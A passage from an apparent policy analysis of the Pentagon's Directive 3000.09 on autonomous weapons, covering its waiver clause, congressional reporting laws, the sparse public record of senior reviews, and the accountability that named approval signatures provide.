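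The auditors did not look at autonomous weapons separately. The cuts could affect these weapons more than most because the 2023 text gave the office more discretion over retesting. The 2012 text required testing of every new operating state, meaning any new condition the software could put the weapon in. The office's director now decides on that extra testing. The services still have a general duty to test any changes, but an office with fewer experts will probably find fewer reasons to order more testing.

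Many autonomous weapons may never reach the test office's oversight list. The directive requires realistic testing whether or not a programme is on the list, but if it isn't, the service that wants the weapon both runs and judges the tests. Cheap drones often cost too little to count as major programmes, and officers at the test office told GAO they feared that the services could use the middle tier route to avoid some operational tests. The department has asked to raise the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

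The reviewers could deal with part of this themselves. They must be satisfied with the test plan before they approve formal development, and any one of them could refuse to sign until the director puts the weapon on the oversight list. The reviewers would then get an independent opinion of the trials before fielding, but this would add work for an office that already has more than it can handle.

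## Waivers and reports to Congress

A waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense lets a service develop or field a non-exempt autonomous weapon without any of the reviewers' signatures. The directive doesn't require anyone to tell Congress about a waiver, but since December 2023 Congress has passed three laws that require the department to report on waivers, reviews and changes to the directive.

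### The two waiver clauses

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request a waiver | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Under Secretary for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, or for Research and Engineering, "or" the Vice Chairman |
| Who decides | Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
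| Ground | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| What a waiver can remove | The senior approvals and the reviewers' checks, except legal review | The senior approvals and all the reviewers' checks |
| Time limit | None | None |

The change from "and" to "or" probably matters most. The 2012 wording reads most naturally as requiring a joint request, which would let a reviewer who objected to a weapon also block a waiver by declining to join. Under the 2023 wording, one official can request a waiver alone, even one whose approval isn't required at that stage. For example, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering doesn't sign before fielding but may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive review by the officials who do.

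The 2023 clause also doesn't exclude weapons that the reviewers have already refused. The flow chart's instruction not to develop or field a refused weapon is in the section that the Deputy Secretary can waive, so a waiver could serve as an appeal. The review has no other appeal process.

The change has a legitimate reason, since senior posts fall vacant and a rule that needs three officials to request a waiver together could fail in a crisis. The Deputy Secretary must still agree. But the Pentagon's new manager for unmanned systems reports to the Deputy Secretary, who may therefore have to decide on a waiver for a drone that this manager is trying to deliver.

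A waiver under the 2023 text removes only the approval requirement and the section on how the review works. The service must still design the weapon for appropriate human judgment, test it under realistic conditions and limit its engagements in time and area. Nobody outside the service has to confirm this unless the test office oversees the programme. If the Army obtained a waiver for the drone that hunts launchers in the desert, it could decide for itself whether 300 clean trials were enough.

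### Why lawyers must still review the weapon

The 2012 clause explicitly excluded legal review from what could be waived, and the 2023 clause doesn't. The checks that the Deputy Secretary can waive also include the two that require reviewers to confirm a legal review. A reader could conclude that the Pentagon may now field an autonomous weapon that no lawyer has examined.

However, the waiver clause doesn't mention paragraph 2.9.c, where the 2023 directive puts the duty to conduct the legal review. That paragraph relies on separate directives on acquisition and the law of war, which a waiver of part of Directive 3000.09 can't suspend. The 2012 text had both the exception and a similar duty in a separate enclosure, so the Department of Defense may have dropped the exception in 2023 as redundant.

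A waiver could still weaken the legal review. Without the senior reviewers' check, nobody outside the service must confirm that the lawyers have finished before troops receive the weapon. Paragraph 2.9.c refers to "intended" acquisitions, which implies that the legal review comes first, but it doesn't set a deadline. The directive also has the department's General Counsel coordinate on the legality of weapons that services submit for senior review. A weapon with a waiver may not be submitted, which would leave the General Counsel only a general role in significant legal issues.

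The department would gain little time by skipping legal review. Under Hegseth's 2026 counter-drone memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. A weapon that searches for targets over a wide area would be harder to review than one that shoots down drones, but the review probably wouldn't take months.

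### What the clause leaves open

The directive doesn't define "urgent military need." A unit under attack from something it can't stop would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether fear of a future war would. Replicator was a response to China's larger forces, and a Deputy Secretary could have called that an urgent military need although no fighting was under way. The 2012 phrase, "urgent military operational need," fitted such a case less well because "operational" suggests forces already carrying out a mission.

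The clause doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over, so a service could keep the weapon for decades after one decision. Modifying the weapon might trigger a review, because the 2023 text requires senior review of an autonomous weapon that modifies an existing one "not previously approved through this review", and a weapon with a waiver has never had that approval. Read strictly, this rule could require a review after the first update to a drone that developers retrain every week. But the Deputy Secretary can waive this rule too, so the result would depend on how broadly the waiver was drafted, and the clause doesn't limit a waiver to one weapon.

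It also doesn't require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons in writing, or to tell the other reviewers and the Working Group.

### The case for and against an exit

Human Rights Watch calls the waiver one of the directive's "significant loopholes" and urges the United States to limit its use. A waiver would remove the extra scrutiny of the senior review for weapons that target people, which the group wants to ban.

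The best argument for allowing waivers is that a country at war can't always wait for a review with no deadline. If soldiers were dying because they lacked a weapon that engineers had already tested, commanders would be tempted to ignore a rule that allowed no exceptions. A waiver at least makes a named official responsible for the decision to skip the review.

Urgent military need is a good argument for having a waiver, but a weaker one for a waiver this open. The exemptions already cover the most obvious emergencies, such as defending a base against many missiles at once. The waiver matters mainly for weapons that go out to attack, that target people, or that operate without human supervision. The three reviewing officials can sign quickly if they have to. Testing takes much longer, and a waiver formally leaves the testing rules in place. The waiver therefore saves the most time when the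 evidence is thin or a reviewer objects, which is when the review is most useful.

Time limits would address much of the criticism while keeping waivers available. In the counter-drone memo, Hegseth told officials to treat delay as an operational risk but also let them grant time-bound approvals. If an approving official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. Similar rules for the senior review, such as giving reviewers 30 days to answer and having waivers expire after 90 days, would make waivers less necessary and keep them from becoming permanent. Vincent reported that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November 2026, so its exact terms may have changed.

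### Three laws that require notice

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year to set defence policy and authorise spending. The acts for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 each contain a provision on the directive. All three require the Secretary of Defense to inform the congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers).

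| Act | What the committees must receive | When | Until | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | A briefing on any change to the directive and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change | No end date | Not specified |
| 2025, section 1066 | A report listing lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review and refused | By 31 December each year, from 2025 | 31 December 2029 | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
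| 2026, section 1061 | Written notice of each waiver, with the rationale, the weapon or technology, and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver | No end date | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |

The 2024 provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), is the narrowest. DefenseScoop (2023) said it was meant to ensure that Congress hears about the next revamp of the directive. The department has to tell the committees only after a change, though, and can do so in a briefing without producing a document. The provision also names Directive 3000.09 without mentioning a successor. If the department cancelled the directive and issued a new one under another number, it would be hard to deny that it had modified the old one, but lawyers could argue over whether the provision covered later changes to the new one.

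The overdue update that the president ordered in June 2026 would require such a briefing. The Pentagon had not produced a new version by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. The 30 days start only when the department makes the change, so a late update also delays the briefing.

Congress would learn the most from the annual report in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The department must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those with waivers, those still under review and those refused, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The first report covers "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so it should reach back before 2025, but the Secretary chooses how far. A weapon that its own service has classed as exempt doesn't belong on any of the four lists. The report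 also would not show how broadly the services read "defending" or "time-critical", although those readings may keep more weapons out of the review than waivers do.

In December 2025, Congress added a requirement that the Secretary notify it of individual waivers. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025) places the requirement in permanent law, where it also covers "any successor directive". The Secretary must give each waiver's expected duration, although the directive doesn't require anyone to set one. "Until the end of hostilities" would probably comply.

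The same section also amended the annual report. The list of waivers must now include weapons that received a waiver of "any legal review" under the directive, and the other lists must cover weapons undergoing or failing legal review. Congress evidently thought a waiver of legal review was possible. The amendment doesn't give the Deputy Secretary the power to grant one, but the department would have to tell the committees if it ever claimed that power.

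Notice of a waiver can arrive after the weapon has been in combat for weeks. If the Deputy Secretary signed a waiver on 1 March, the notice would be due by 31 March. None of the three acts requires the department to report how many of the weapons it fielded under the waiver, whether they hit anything by mistake, or whether a review followed. The acts also don't require the department to keep the senior review. If the department abolished it, there would be no more waivers to report and no new entries for the annual lists.

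### The unfinished 2027 act

The act for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, the week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. In a memo published on 3 December, the Pentagon planned to keep working with Congress that month on legal authorities for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

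The Senate committee's version would write the review process into law. It would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. This would fill the largest gap in the existing duties, which cover decisions about weapons but not how the weapons then perform. Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a fault before anyone dies.

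### What has become public

No annual report or waiver appears to have become public. The first report was due on 31 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated on 26 March, summarises all three duties but mentions no delivered report or waiver. DefenseScoop (2024) had already described officials as "tight-lipped" about reviews before the reports were due.

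The silence has several possible explanations. The department may have delivered a report that the committees did not publish, since unclassified reports aren't automatically published. The report may be late. Its lists may be empty, because it isn't clear that the department has reviewed many weapons. The department may also have ignored the law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has refused to follow some directions in the 2026 act, or has denied that Congress can limit its power in this way. That makes refusal plausible, but it isn't evidence about this report. A committee could settle the matter by saying whether it had received the report. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

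### What Congress could do with a report

Even a short report would let the committees check the department's statements against each other. If the Deputy Secretary gave a waiver an expected duration of six months, and a year later the weapon was still in service but not on the list of weapons under review, the committees could ask why. If a weapon appeared on both the refusal list and the waiver list, they would know that the Deputy Secretary had overridden the reviewers. When a service asks for money for a drone that it describes as autonomous, and the drone is on none of the lists, the service must regard it as exempt, semi-autonomous or not yet ready for review. The committees could then ask for the written determination that the 2023 text expects for exempt weapons.

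None of the three acts gives Congress a vote on a waiver, so the weapon can stay in use while members object. War on the Rocks adds that Congress can't legally enforce its reporting requirements against an executive branch that ignores them, and has to use hearings, its control of funding, or impeachment instead. Hearings may become more likely. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee, according to Greenberg Traurig.

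Congress's stronger tool is its control of funding. The new majorities will write the defence bills for fiscal year 2028, starting from the president's budget request in February 2027. They could bar spending on any autonomous weapon whose waiver has run past its stated duration, or withhold part of the Deputy Secretary's office budget until the annual report arrives.

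## How often the review has been used

The clearest public statement on how often the senior review has been used came in March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed it. Officials have since stopped answering the question. In the Associated Press report *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) could not establish whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, and a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say.

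### The public record

In 2019, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith said: "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense quoted her in *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), an article about an Army programme called ATLAS. The programme had drawn headlines about killing machines after the Army posted a contracting notice asking for technology to help combat vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could manually. The article raised the possibility that the directive's waiver clause had let secret programmes include lethal AI, which Smith denied.

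Smith used the word "required", so her statement doesn't cover weapons that fitted an exemption, weapons that their own service had classed as semi-autonomous, or experimental weapons that had not reached formal development. Breaking Defense suggested in 2023 that the department might also have waived the review for a weapon that would otherwise have needed it. Smith's wording allows this, but it is less likely because she was responding to a point about waivers.

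Smith also depended on what the services had told the Pentagon's central offices. As far as the reporter could tell, the Army had not officially informed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's hub for AI, about ATLAS. The center learned of it because someone noticed the advertisement. ATLAS was small, and the Army insisted that a human would always decide to fire, so it isn't an example of a missed review. But a borderline weapon could have gone unnoticed by the central offices in the same way.

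Three weeks after Smith's statement, the Congressional Research Service wrote in a primer that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and that "therefore, no weapon system has gone through the senior-level review process to date". The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow. The primer distinguishes lethal autonomous weapons from human-supervised ones, but its account of the review includes some supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. The department could have reviewed one of those without developing any lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2020) repeated the claim in December 2020.

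The table groups the public statements by what they rule out. If no weapon was required to have a review, nobody had to request one. If no weapon has completed a review, a review could still be under way, or the reviewers could have refused a weapon. If officials won't disclose the number, it could be anything, including zero.

| Date | Who | Substance | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Elissa Smith, to Breaking Defense | No weapon had been required to undergo the review | None required |
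| March 2019 | Congressional Research Service | No weapon had gone through it | None completed |
| December 2020 | Congressional Research Service | The same | None completed |
| 2022 | Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, for CSIS | No part of the department had even tried | None attempted |
| November 2022 | Congressional Research Service | No weapon was "known" to have gone through it | None known to be completed |
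| January 2023 | Unnamed official, in notes by Human Rights Watch | Could not comment on individual weapons | Not disclosed |
| Summer 2023 | Michael Horowitz, to DefenseScoop | Could not comment on any particular weapon | Not disclosed |
| August 2023 | Unnamed senior expert, to DefenseScoop | "We have started that process" | Hint of use |
| September 2023 and later | Pentagon spokesperson, to DefenseScoop | Nothing to add on past or current reviews | Not disclosed |
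| November 2023 | Pentagon spokeswoman, to Bajak | Would not say whether an assessment was under way | Not disclosed |
| March 2026 | Congressional Research Service | Describes the review but gives no number | Not disclosed |

The Congressional Research Service's wording became more cautious over these years. Its May 2023 edition no longer included the sentence about reviews, but still stated flatly that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote only that the country was "not known" to have any. By March 2026, the primer stated that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or had already developed them. Kelley Sayler is named on the 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026 editions, so a change of author doesn't explain the shift. It may reflect new information, or the lack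 of any official statement she could still cite.

Human Rights Watch attributes the "known" wording to a 2019 report, but it comes from the November 2022 edition. The date matters because the statements from 2019 were firm and the uncertainty came later.

The most telling refusal came in January 2023, when campaigners asked whether any weapon had undergone review under the 2012 version of the directive, which the department had just replaced. An official replied that he could not comment on individual systems, though they had not asked about a particular one. The department could have given a number without identifying a weapon, and it had been willing to give one four years earlier.

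The strongest hint that a review has taken place is only one anonymous answer to a reporter. At a technology conference in August 2023, a Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI said that the process had started, but hesitated to say more because "it's not unclassified". The expert added that officials were putting the rigour of the directive's 2023 version into practice. By "that process", the expert could have meant reviewing a weapon or setting up the Working Group and its procedures. The concern about classification fits the first meaning better, since the 2023 text is public.

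In 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. This statement covers only AI in use, so it leaves out any weapon that reviewers have approved for development but that no unit has received. It may also leave out older automation such as the Phalanx, which chooses targets in its automatic mode without modern AI. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorised offensive, fully autonomous weapons for deployment, but also no direct statement from the department that it was not deploying them.

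### Five explanations

The early statements make it likely that the department held no senior review in the directive's first ten years. The number held since January 2023 is unknown. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No qualifying weapon existed | Offensive autonomous weapons stay in the laboratory, and commanders don't ask for them |
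| The exemptions covered the weapons that did exist | Every autonomous weapon in service is a supervised defence |
| Programmes were designed or labelled to avoid review | Some weapons could select their own targets, but policy makes a person do it |
| The procedure was too unclear or slow | Officials complain about the procedure before 2023 and request reviews soon after |
| The department held reviews in secret | Officials refuse to comment and don't deny it |

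### Weapons nobody asked for, and weapons the exemptions covered

The technology for at least one kind of non-exempt weapon is older than the directive. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radars since the early 1990s. The Pentagon seems to have lacked the desire for such weapons more than the ability to build them. In 2019 the Breaking Defense reporter wrote that every officer and official he had asked over at least eight years wanted AI to help people rather than replace them, preferably in work such as logistics and maintenance. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told Bajak in 2023 that "There's no AI running around on its own".

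Officials have an obvious reason to tell reporters this, but the weapons in service support their account. Those that could choose their own targets were defensive: the Navy's Aegis, the Phalanx, the Army version of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets, and the active protection systems that defend tanks against missiles. The tank defences were only entering service in 2019, seven years after the first directive, so the exemptions covered new weapons as well as old ones. Exemption is the best-supported explanation for the weapons that existed, but it doesn't explain why no service proposed an offensive autonomous weapon.

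Lack of demand is a much weaker explanation for the years since 2023. Bajak reported little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. NDTV reported that the targeting doctrine of April 2026 warned that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to Vincent, the department was setting deadlines for its Autonomous Warfare Command by December. Just Security also mentions that Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually become fully autonomous.

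None of this proves that a weapon has needed approval. The jet skis could still be an experiment, or an operator could choose their targets. But for no reviews to be required in 2026, every such project would have to be at an early stage, exempt, or designed so that a person selects the targets.

### Programmes that kept a person in the decision

Anduril's Altius drones, which could reportedly carry out a whole mission but wait for an operator's approval, come closest to what the avoidance explanation predicts. But a customer who wanted a human to make the decision would buy the same drone with the same approval step. Demonstrating avoidance would require a programme whose managers removed or postponed an autonomous mode and gave the review as their reason. Zachary Kallenborn's remark that autonomous targeting would have lengthened Replicator's schedule shows the incentive, but he was an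 outside analyst describing what managers would face.

Colonel Pelini's mistaken belief that counter-drone weapons needed a human decision is better evidence of misunderstanding than of deliberate avoidance. His belief could have affected the weapons' design, because he led the work on what they should be able to do, but he wasn't trying to avoid the review. Explaining the directive better would fix misunderstanding, while a faster review would address deliberate avoidance.

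The services could also add a lot of autonomy to weapons without needing the review. In 2020, Mike White, who directed the Pentagon's hypersonic weapons work, wanted to use autonomy and AI to "optimize flight characteristics", according to CSIS. Such software would help control a missile's flight without selecting its target. Nothing suggests White chose this use to avoid the approvals, but it helps explain why the Pentagon had no weapon to review even though it talked constantly about autonomy.

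ATLAS is a poor example of relabelling, because the Army was correcting a description that had made the project sound more autonomous than it was. After headlines about the project, the Army added a paragraph to its notice promising to follow legal and ethical standards, including the directive, but it did not change the project. Breaking Defense attributes the confusion to military jargon, in which software can "engage" a target by helping a soldier aim.

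### A procedure that was hard to start

There is good evidence that the old procedure was unclear, beyond Scharre's complaint that programme offices didn't know how to start a review. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020 that the department was writing a handbook to guide senior leaders through the process, and two years later it still described the handbook as in development. In his *NOTEWORTHY* commentary on the new version of the directive, Scharre (2023) inferred from the number of procedural clarifications that people inside the department had been asking for guidance.

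Allen also thought the review was demanding. He counted 11 requirements beyond ordinary law and policy, each needing considerable evidence. He warned that the process could become impossible to complete if every retraining of a machine learning model needed another review. The 2023 text partly addressed that problem by requiring a new review only for substantial changes.

However, an unclear procedure can only deter people who want to use it. The 2012 text named the three officials who had to approve a weapon, so a service that badly wanted one could have started by contacting any of their offices. Nobody appears to have said publicly that they gave up seeking approval. The confusion probably discouraged some officers from considering autonomy at all, but it is unlikely to have stopped a programme for ten years if a general supported it.

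If the procedure had been the main obstacle, requests should have followed soon after the department fixed it. The remark that the process had started came seven months after the new version took effect, which is consistent with this, but the department's interest in autonomous drones was also growing at the time.

### Reviews behind closed doors

Reviews probably did not take place in secret before 2019. If they had, Smith would have had to be misinformed or untruthful, and she could have declined to comment instead. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, argued in 2019 that rivals had reason to doubt the Pentagon's word. He cited Robert Work's wish for adversaries "to wonder what's behind the black curtain", Breaking Defense reported. But a department that wanted its rivals to wonder would probably have refused to answer, because a denial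 would make them less uncertain if they believed it.

Since 2023 the department has behaved more as Work described. Its refusals to comment are weak evidence of a secret review, because officials might refuse whether or not one had taken place. If they would refuse nine times out of ten after a review and half the time without one, a reader who initially thought a review was as likely as not would then put the chance at about 64 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate why silence should change a reader's opinion only moderately.

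The department also had a reason to stop answering before it held any review. If it had reported no reviews and later refused to answer, the refusal would suggest that something had changed, so officials who expected a first review would do better to start refusing before it happened. The refusals may therefore have begun when officials started to take the possibility of a review seriously, rather than when the first weapon reached them.

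### Restraint or failure

Allen wrote in 2022 that "no DOD organization has even tried" to get the three signatures, and called this perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the process was. But his paper also describes a colonel and a four-star general who thought that policy required a human decision, which weakens his argument. If officers believed that autonomy was forbidden, their failure to apply is weak evidence of how strict the reviewers would have been.

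Scharre told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the directive is a stop sign and not a red light, meaning that a service must halt and check before it proceeds. On this view, an empty record does not count against the directive, which was never meant to produce a steady flow of autonomous weapons or to prevent them. But with an empty record, nobody knew whether the check worked. Horowitz similarly defended the design before he rewrote the directive, calling its fundamental approach "sound" in an interview that Allen quotes.

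Critics say the rule has been useful to the US government even though it is untested. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023), an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare argues that the undefined standard of human judgment let senior officials insist for years that the United States was not building "killer robots". Human Rights Watch objects mainly that the directive bans no autonomous weapons and falls short of the treaty rules the group proposes, but it also criticises the lack of transparency. It wants the department to open the reviews to scrutiny so outsiders can monitor the policy, and to clarify who decides when a weapon needs review.

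The evidence needed to show whether the record reflects restraint or failure isn't public. Restraint would require a case where a service considered an offensive autonomous weapon and dropped it because it could not meet the directive's conditions, while failure would require a weapon that should have gone to the reviewers and didn't. Pelini's mistake is the closest thing to either. A rumour about the directive seems to have kept people in the decision, but the weapon was of an exempt kind, for which the drafters had accepted more autonomy.

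The annual lists for Congress would show any refusals, but not proposals that a service abandoned before submitting them. The Working Group's records would be more useful here. If programme offices had asked for advice, heard that their weapon would probably fail the review and changed the design, the review requirement would have influenced weapons even though no review took place.

### Whether the 2023 text made approval easier

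Klare sees the 2023 version as a road map to approval. He notes that the phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in it and nowhere in the old one, and he takes this to mean that designers can secure approval by methodically completing the directive's requirements. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive "is not a policy of self-restraint" and that it facilitates American development of autonomous weapons.

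The new version makes it easier to apply for review. It provides an address and a Working Group that Horowitz described to DefenseScoop as essentially a "clearing house" for people with questions about their systems. The review may not be easier to pass, however. In the general policy section, "sufficient confidence" describes what testing and training should provide, and the three reviewers can still refuse a weapon that has completed every test. The number of conditions the reviewers must verify across the two stages has increased from 11 to 14, with the additions covering AI principles and risks to things that aren't targets.

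The Department of Defense titled the flow chart as an aid to "Determine If Senior Review and Approval is Required". It helps managers check whether a weapon needs approval but doesn't explain how to get it, so it helps applicants less than Klare suggests. With the wider exemptions for networked defence and uncrewed vehicles, more managers will find that their weapon doesn't need approval. The clearest loosening in 2023 was therefore for weapons exempt from review, and a count of approvals would not show it.

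Horowitz gave a more modest account of the rewrite's purpose, telling reporters in January 2023 that the department wanted "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of what the directive required, according to Breaking Defense. Clearer language could restrain a service that had read the old text loosely and encourage one that had thought it banned such weapons. The net effect depends on which mistake was more common, and most public examples are of officers who thought the rule was stricter than it was. This gives Klare's prediction some support, even if his reading of the text goes too far.

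More than three years after the directive was rewritten, no offensive autonomous weapon was publicly known to have passed the review. The Replicator systems that the department named either left target selection to a person or appeared to be unarmed. Approvals could be classified, and development takes years, so a weapon approved in 2024 might not have reached troops yet. Still, if the new procedure had quickly led to large numbers of such weapons, some would probably have become known through contracts, exercises or the war in Iran.

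Applicants may also get less help than the 2023 text promised. According to KJZZ's account of an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon division that teaches programme teams about the department's responsible AI guidelines was authorised in 2023 to hire 10 people. It had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on AI projects told the auditors that more access to this expertise would help them. The auditors didn't examine senior reviews, and the division is separate from the Working Group, but applicants must now meet two new conditions on AI principles with fewer specialists to consult than the department had planned.

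## What a named signature achieves

Since no senior review is publicly known to have taken place, the case for it rests on how officials can be expected to behave when they have to sign. The directive doesn't spell this reasoning out, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Officials who know that their names will be on an approval take more care over it.
2. They have the evidence and the time to judge the weapon.
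3. They can refuse, and nobody will overrule them.
4. Forces use the weapon that the officials approved, in the way they approved.
5. Someone can later make the officials answer for the approval.

If all five hold, named approval should keep some bad weapons out of the field. If any get through, someone will have to explain the decision to approve them, and take the blame if the explanation is poor.

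### Whether three names bring more care

An official who signs alone knows who will face questions after an accident, whereas each of three signatories can hope that the other two reviewed the weapon more carefully. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) used "the problem of many hands" to describe the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it. He wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and was free to do, rather than always blaming the person at the top or spreading the blame across the whole organisation.

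The senior review handles one part of this problem well. The directive requires all three officials to approve a weapon, so none of them can say that it would have passed without their approval. Under a majority vote, each could say so if all three had voted yes.

Unanimity doesn't stop reviewers from relying on each other, though. Suppose, using invented figures, that one careful official working alone would catch a serious fault 60 per cent of the time. At least one of three equally careful officials, checking independently, would catch it about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if each relaxed because the others were also checking, and caught only 25 per cent of faults, the three together would catch about 58 per cent, slightly fewer than the one careful official. Extra signatures can therefore make a review worse if they reduce each person's effort enough.

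The reviewers also don't check independently, because the Working Group prepares one file for all of them. If the file leaves out the trials in which the weapon confused two kinds of vehicle, all three reviewers will probably miss the fault, even if they read diligently. They could reduce this risk by dividing the work, with the Vice Chairman questioning the officers who would use the weapon, the under secretary for the relevant stage questioning the engineers, and each recording what they had checked. The directive allows this but doesn't require it.

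### Evidence, time and machines that learn

Reviewers have far more time than the officer who launches the weapon. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, builds on this advantage in her chapter *Meaningful Human Command*. She starts from the philosopher Peter Asaro's standard that a person who decides on lethal force needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. Wars are getting faster, and Devitt argues that practice can speed up a trained reaction but not deliberate reasoning, so people should do the reasoning beforehand.

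Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they later lose the ability to choose. In an "advance control directive", military decision-makers would similarly specify, before an autonomous weapon is deployed, what it may do. They would first have to work with the weapon extensively in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulators would slow down fast weapons and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow and judge their decisions. After an incident, lawyers could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

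The comparison with medicine is limited because patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander who writes such a document puts other people at risk without their consent. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for the method to satisfy ethical and legal concerns. But she gives a good reason to think that approval given months ahead can carry responsibility, provided the person giving it knows the weapon well.

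Senior reviewers have time to consider a weapon but may not know enough about it. The directive doesn't require an under secretary to watch a trial or try the controls. Reviewers may know the weapon only through the Working Group's summary, which would give them much less knowledge than Devitt would expect of the people who write her document.

Some philosophers doubt that any amount of preparation would be enough. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can, in principle, predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, neither its maker nor its operator can do that, so it seems unfair to blame them for the result.

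This objection is serious under Devitt's own conditions for responsibility, which include knowledge, the ability to make the decision and reasonable foresight of its consequences. So a person who could not have foreseen the outcome is not to blame. However, a reviewer can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. Test results let the reviewers estimate how many mistaken attacks to expect. They can't know when or where these attacks will happen, but they chose to accept them. If the testers could not estimate the rate, the reviewers are responsible for approving the weapon without an estimate.

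The directive also narrows Matthias's gap by requiring a new review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially. A drone that learned in flight would be much harder to approve than one that developers retrain and test between missions, because it could come to differ from the approved version during a single sortie.

### Refusing, and being talked out of it

Any one reviewer can stop a weapon, but the Deputy Secretary can waive the review and the department's leaders can rewrite the rule. Making a reviewer's refusal final would be a bad rule, because a single mistaken or vindictive official could then block a useful weapon permanently. The argument for a named signature only requires that overruling a reviewer be difficult and visible to someone outside the chain of command.

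A formal waiver partly achieves this. It makes the Deputy Secretary responsible for the decision, and Congress must be told of it. A refusal followed by a waiver therefore leaves a record, even if that record is classified.

A signature does not show whether the official was pressured into giving it. Suppose an under secretary has doubts about a drone that the Secretary wants, and signs after a difficult meeting. The file looks the same as if the under secretary had been satisfied. The review is more likely to fail this way than through an open clash, because the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary outrank both under secretaries, and a waiver attracts attention that a third signature does not.

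Devitt's conditions excuse a person who was coerced into a decision, but a difficult meeting is not coercion. The under secretary could refuse and risk losing the job. Thompson was also sceptical of officials who defend themselves by saying that somebody else would have done the same in their place. A reviewer who signs under pressure is still accountable for the signature, and the Secretary is accountable for the pressure if anyone learns of it. A written statement of doubts in the file would help both the reviewer and a later investigator, but the directive doesn't require one.

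### Approving a weapon and ordering an attack

Reviewers approve a type of weapon for certain missions, places and targets, while a commander decides to use it in one place on one day. The commander may know that a ferry is running late, that the enemy has moved or that the attack no longer matters much. The law of war requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and nobody can do that without such facts, so reviewers can't do it when they sign an approval two years earlier.

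The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) leaves both reviewers and commanders responsible. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, training, doctrine and approval. So a commander can't defend an unlawful attack by citing the three reviewers' signatures, and the reviewers can't excuse a weapon that mistakes buses for launchers by saying that a commander chose to launch it.

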